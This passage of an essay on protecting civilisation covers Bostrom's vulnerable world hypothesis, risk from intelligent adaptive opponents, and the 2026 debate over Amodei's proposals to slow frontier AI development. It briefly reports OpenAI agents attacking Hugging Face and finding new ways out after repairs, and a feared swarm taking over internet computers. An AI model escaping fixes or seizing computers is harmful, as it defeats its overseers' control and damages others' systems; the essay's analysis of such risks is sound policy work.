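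Knowledge needs protecting as well, since survivors who cannot make fertiliser or medicines may decline for generations. It is unclear how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse. Stores of knowledge add little if recovery is likely anyway, but otherwise they may be among the cheapest protections available, provided that people can read them without electricity.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

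Refuges and reserves are for use after a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to prevent catastrophes from technologies that do not exist yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball so far more through luck than through careful policy.

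Bostrom's example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later, somebody would have destroyed a city, and then somebody else would have destroyed another.

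Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over ten years. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

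He considers the usual countermeasures and finds that none works in every case. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, but not if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. More careful risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads to some other measure.

Reducing the number of people with destructive motives would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving it might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any of six bands, from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million. Halving the total number of willing people moves that total down by only about 0.3 of a band (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is 5 per cent of the six-band range.

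That leaves two powers that he thinks would protect against most black balls. One is global governance strong enough to make every state comply when civilisation is at stake. The other is extremely effective preventive policing. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone this way would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year.

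Bostrom argues that such a system would have to exist in advance, though it could stay switched off until it was needed. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, leaving no time to build a surveillance network or negotiate a treaty. He admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely.

This protects less against unforeseen dangers than it seems to, because the AI systems and the officers have to recognise an act as dangerous. Before Szilard's discovery, nobody would have suspected a man with a battery and a sheet of glass. The system shortens the time between identifying a threat and stopping it, but it does not protect against a technology whose first use causes the disaster.

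It would also create new dangers, several of which Bostrom lists himself. Surveillance on this scale could protect a dictator from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular beliefs. A world government would be a single point of failure, because no rival state would remain to show a better way. Oppression might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is steadily making the world more vulnerable and points to the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

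If the system halved Ord's 1 in 30 risk, it would avert a catastrophe with probability 1 in 60. Ord counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so a system with more than a 1 in 60 chance of leading to one would do more harm than good. It is hard to see how anyone could show that the chance was smaller. Bostrom does not say whether the system would do more good than harm. Narrower steps carry much less risk of tyranny. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories do not need their own machines. But each of these steps requires somebody to have identified the threat.

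### Opponents that adapt

Resilience requires survivors and enough time to adapt. People can ration food and change their plans during a disaster that unfolds over months, but not during one that unfolds in seconds. As an example of a fast event, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention sudden price swings on stock exchanges, where trading programs react to one another faster than people can follow. They add that what counts as fast depends on the people responding, so better tools can make up for some of the lost time.

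Intelligent opponents are harder to protect against. A natural disaster that is neither everywhere at once nor carried by people would reach every human only through extraordinary bad luck, but an agent that wants to reach everyone can study the survival plans and prepare for them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this agency risk, and their examples of possible agents include hostile people and machines. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale when they found a new way out within days of the company's repairs.

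Suppose that humanity faces two threats. The first is unthinking and has a 0.1 chance of starting, a 0.2 chance of spreading and a 0.05 chance of killing the survivors, so its probability of causing extinction is 0.001. The second is an intelligent opponent, which has only a 0.02 chance of appearing but a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of the two later stages, so its probability of causing extinction is 0.0162. Refuges that halve the first threat's chance of killing the survivors, but do nothing against the second, reduce the total risk by only about 3 per cent.

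Secrecy would help against such an opponent, but it makes a refuge harder to inspect, and nobody would know whether the refuge worked. Variety may be a better answer, because an opponent would have to defeat ten different kinds of refuge separately. Still, judging by the figures, the best time to stop an intelligent opponent is probably before it exists, and not knowing the cause matters more for prevention than for any other layer of protection.

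### Slowing AI development to gain time

Bostrom wants people to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He concedes that this makes no sense if no one has any idea beforehand which technologies will be dangerous, so he assumes that there are some clues. To slow a whole field, people need to know only that it tends to produce dangerous surprises.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks AI developers to slow the growth in their models' capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

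He proposes that each developer give outside evaluators the access its own employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for better daily operations, alignment with human values, more testing, and research into what happens inside models.

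In the backlog model of undiscovered failures, halving the rate at which new failures arrive halves the backlog, even if no one knows what the failures are. A slowdown is therefore one of the few general measures that could help against a threat that does not exist yet.

Delay does harm, and Amodei begins with that point. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026), an opinion column, warns that a slowdown could mean late diagnoses and fewer useful tools for patients. It cites 1,614 medical devices using AI that American regulators had authorised by June 2026. Many of those are specialised tools, which a limit on frontier models need not affect, but the column also describes a frontier model helping to look for new antibiotics.

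Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year, so that a year's delay would mean 5 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 1,600. That is a small reduction for anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the risk from AI. But the same calculation would justify delaying almost anything that somebody has linked to extinction, so the case for delay depends on evidence that it would lower the risk at all.

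The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), another opinion column, recalls that Amodei was research director at OpenAI in 2019, when the company held back its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive. But one excessive warning is weak evidence that the next is also excessive, particularly when the next follows an actual attack. The column argues more convincingly that a slowdown might protect the large companies that call for it, because they can bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

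Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public despite his concern. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can punish the banks.

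Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the proposal for a slowdown and that China saw it as an attempt to hold the country back. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That essay, published in November, calls for legislation and describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

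Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) says on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with hardly any argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

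Lifland's group has also estimated how much time some of Amodei's measures would gain. One of these measures is a 60- to 90-day wait before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
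| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the waiting periods apply throughout the rapid progress the group expects. Even so, two months is much less than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. His other proposals, such as letting the government block a dangerous model, might add more time.

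A slowdown can also make failures harder to find. Some appear only when a great many people use a system, or when agents meet conditions that no tester set up. If developers halve the rate at which new failures arrive, but each failure takes twice as long to find because their models are kept out of use, the backlog stays the same. The waiting period avoids much of this problem because it restricts only the use of a new model to build other models. People could still use the model for other work and report what goes wrong.

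Developers cannot observe the failures of a model that does not exist yet, however long they delay. Amodei argues for this reason that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Studying the alignment of those early models, he writes, would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's systems may likewise reveal little about those of 2029, since emergent misalignment barely showed in weaker models. If so, several shorter delays, each after a more capable model appears, would teach developers more than one long delay now. Lifland's group would answer that by then one of those models might be too dangerous to learn from. In either case, developers would have each new model before they knew how it fails, so they would need to limit what it could access from the first day.
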